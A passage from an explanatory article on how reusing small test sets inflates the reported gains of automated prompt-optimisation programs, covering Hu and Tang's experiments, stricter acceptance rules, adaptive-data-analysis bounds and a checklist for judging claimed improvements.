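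Suppose a program tests one proposal per round on new questions, every proposal lowers true accuracy by 1 point, and the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points. About 40 percent of proposals will still appear to be improvements. Over 20 rounds, the program will accept about eight proposals. Their reported gains will add up to about 23 points, while true accuracy will fall by about 8. Testing four proposals per round would make this worse, because the highest of four scores is more likely to be a lucky one.

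Hu and Tang's full runs gave clearer evidence of large false gains than of actual declines. In one follow-up on classifying questions, a 4-billion-parameter model started from an already good instruction and used 16 questions. Over eight runs, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Earlier runs had suggested a decline on bank messages, but the planned study did not confirm it.

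### How a lucky score can block improvements

When every round uses the same questions, luck in the current instruction's score can also block good changes. Suppose an instruction is right 70 percent of the time but scores 80 percent on the test set by luck. A new version that is right 74 percent of the time and scores 74 percent will lose to it. But if the new version is lucky on the same questions, it may score 84 percent and win. A lucky score therefore blocks fewer good changes when later versions share more of the luck.

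Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gain from changes accepted after an earlier success was too high by 5.2 points on average, while their model for new questions implied an overstatement of 9.7 points.

Lock-in may help when most proposals are harmful. In a small comparison with three runs per method, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of accepted changes but reduced the final held-out gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

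### Stricter acceptance rules

Hu and Tang compared the rule of keeping whatever scores higher with three stricter rules. In the planned study with 16 questions, none of the stricter rules reliably improved the final instruction.

- A significance test at the 5 percent level ended 7.4 points below the simple rule for the smaller model at classifying questions, and 12.3 points below it for the larger one. With 16 questions, a new version has to answer at least five more correctly to pass, so the test rejects most real improvements.
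- A Bayesian rule, which used earlier runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average. The 95 percent interval ran from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above.
- A rule that used half the questions to pick a version and the other half to confirm it ended 1.6 points below on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Bayesian rule beat the simple one by 0.77 points per decision when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new questions. It accepted a change 8 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the simple rule, and so avoided many harmful changes. It did not keep that advantage in whole runs on the same questions, perhaps because lock-in already made the simple rule more cautious.

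A larger test set does not always lead to a better choice. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a published program that searches for better instructions, on a question-classification task. With 16 test questions, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. With 256, the reported gain was much more accurate, but the held-out gain was still about 19 points. The smaller set let GEPA try many more instructions within the same budget.

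The most reliable remedy was to keep the selection as it was and check its result separately. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the selection had not used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred unused questions.

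### The theory of test-set reuse

Reusing the same measurements does the most damage when earlier results influence what someone tests next. Suppose 400 people guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best guesser will score about 55 percent. An analyst who sees all the scores could reverse the answers of everyone who scored below 50 percent, then take a majority vote across all 400 people. That vote would score about 69 percent on the same questions but only 50 percent on new ones.

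*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reduce this problem by limiting what people learn from the test set. One argument in the paper relies on counting the possible histories of answers. If all the earlier answers fit into k bits (yes-or-no digits), there are at most 2ᵏ histories, and each leads to one final version. If any one version has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the final version has one is at most 2ᵏβ.

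For a test of n questions, the chance that a fixed version scores more than ε too high is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an analyst makes 20 queries and wants to be 99 percent sure that the final score is at most 10 points too high. If each answer is only "better" or "not better", about 920 questions are enough. If each answer is a score rounded to the nearest percent, the same calculation gives about 4,800.

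These guarantees are cautious. In Hu and Tang's planned study, each round had five possible results because the program kept one of four proposals or none. With 256 questions, the argument guarantees only that the final score is at most 26 points too high in 95 percent of runs, but the average excess was between 1 and 5 points.

Dwork and colleagues also developed Thresholdout, which compares each result on the training data with the result on the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of results that fail to hold up grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a stricter separation, in which researchers develop hypotheses on one set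 of data and use the other only to confirm them before publication.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Find out which data influenced the choice, including the results of abandoned versions and the decision when to stop. None of those data can serve as an independent check.
2. Check whether the gain comes from real outcomes or from a model's predictions. An accurate model and a second sample do not make predicted gains reliable.
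3. If the estimate uses IPW, ask how the analysts know the probabilities of past treatment and how many people matched the new rule.
4. Compare the old and new options on the same unused data, and look at the interval as well as the average.
5. Ask how many times anyone has consulted the test set, and how much they learned each time.
6. Look for errors that the check shares with the original score, such as the same source, the same formula or the same missing part of the goal.
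7. Decide how large a gain would justify the change, and check whether the interval excludes anything smaller.
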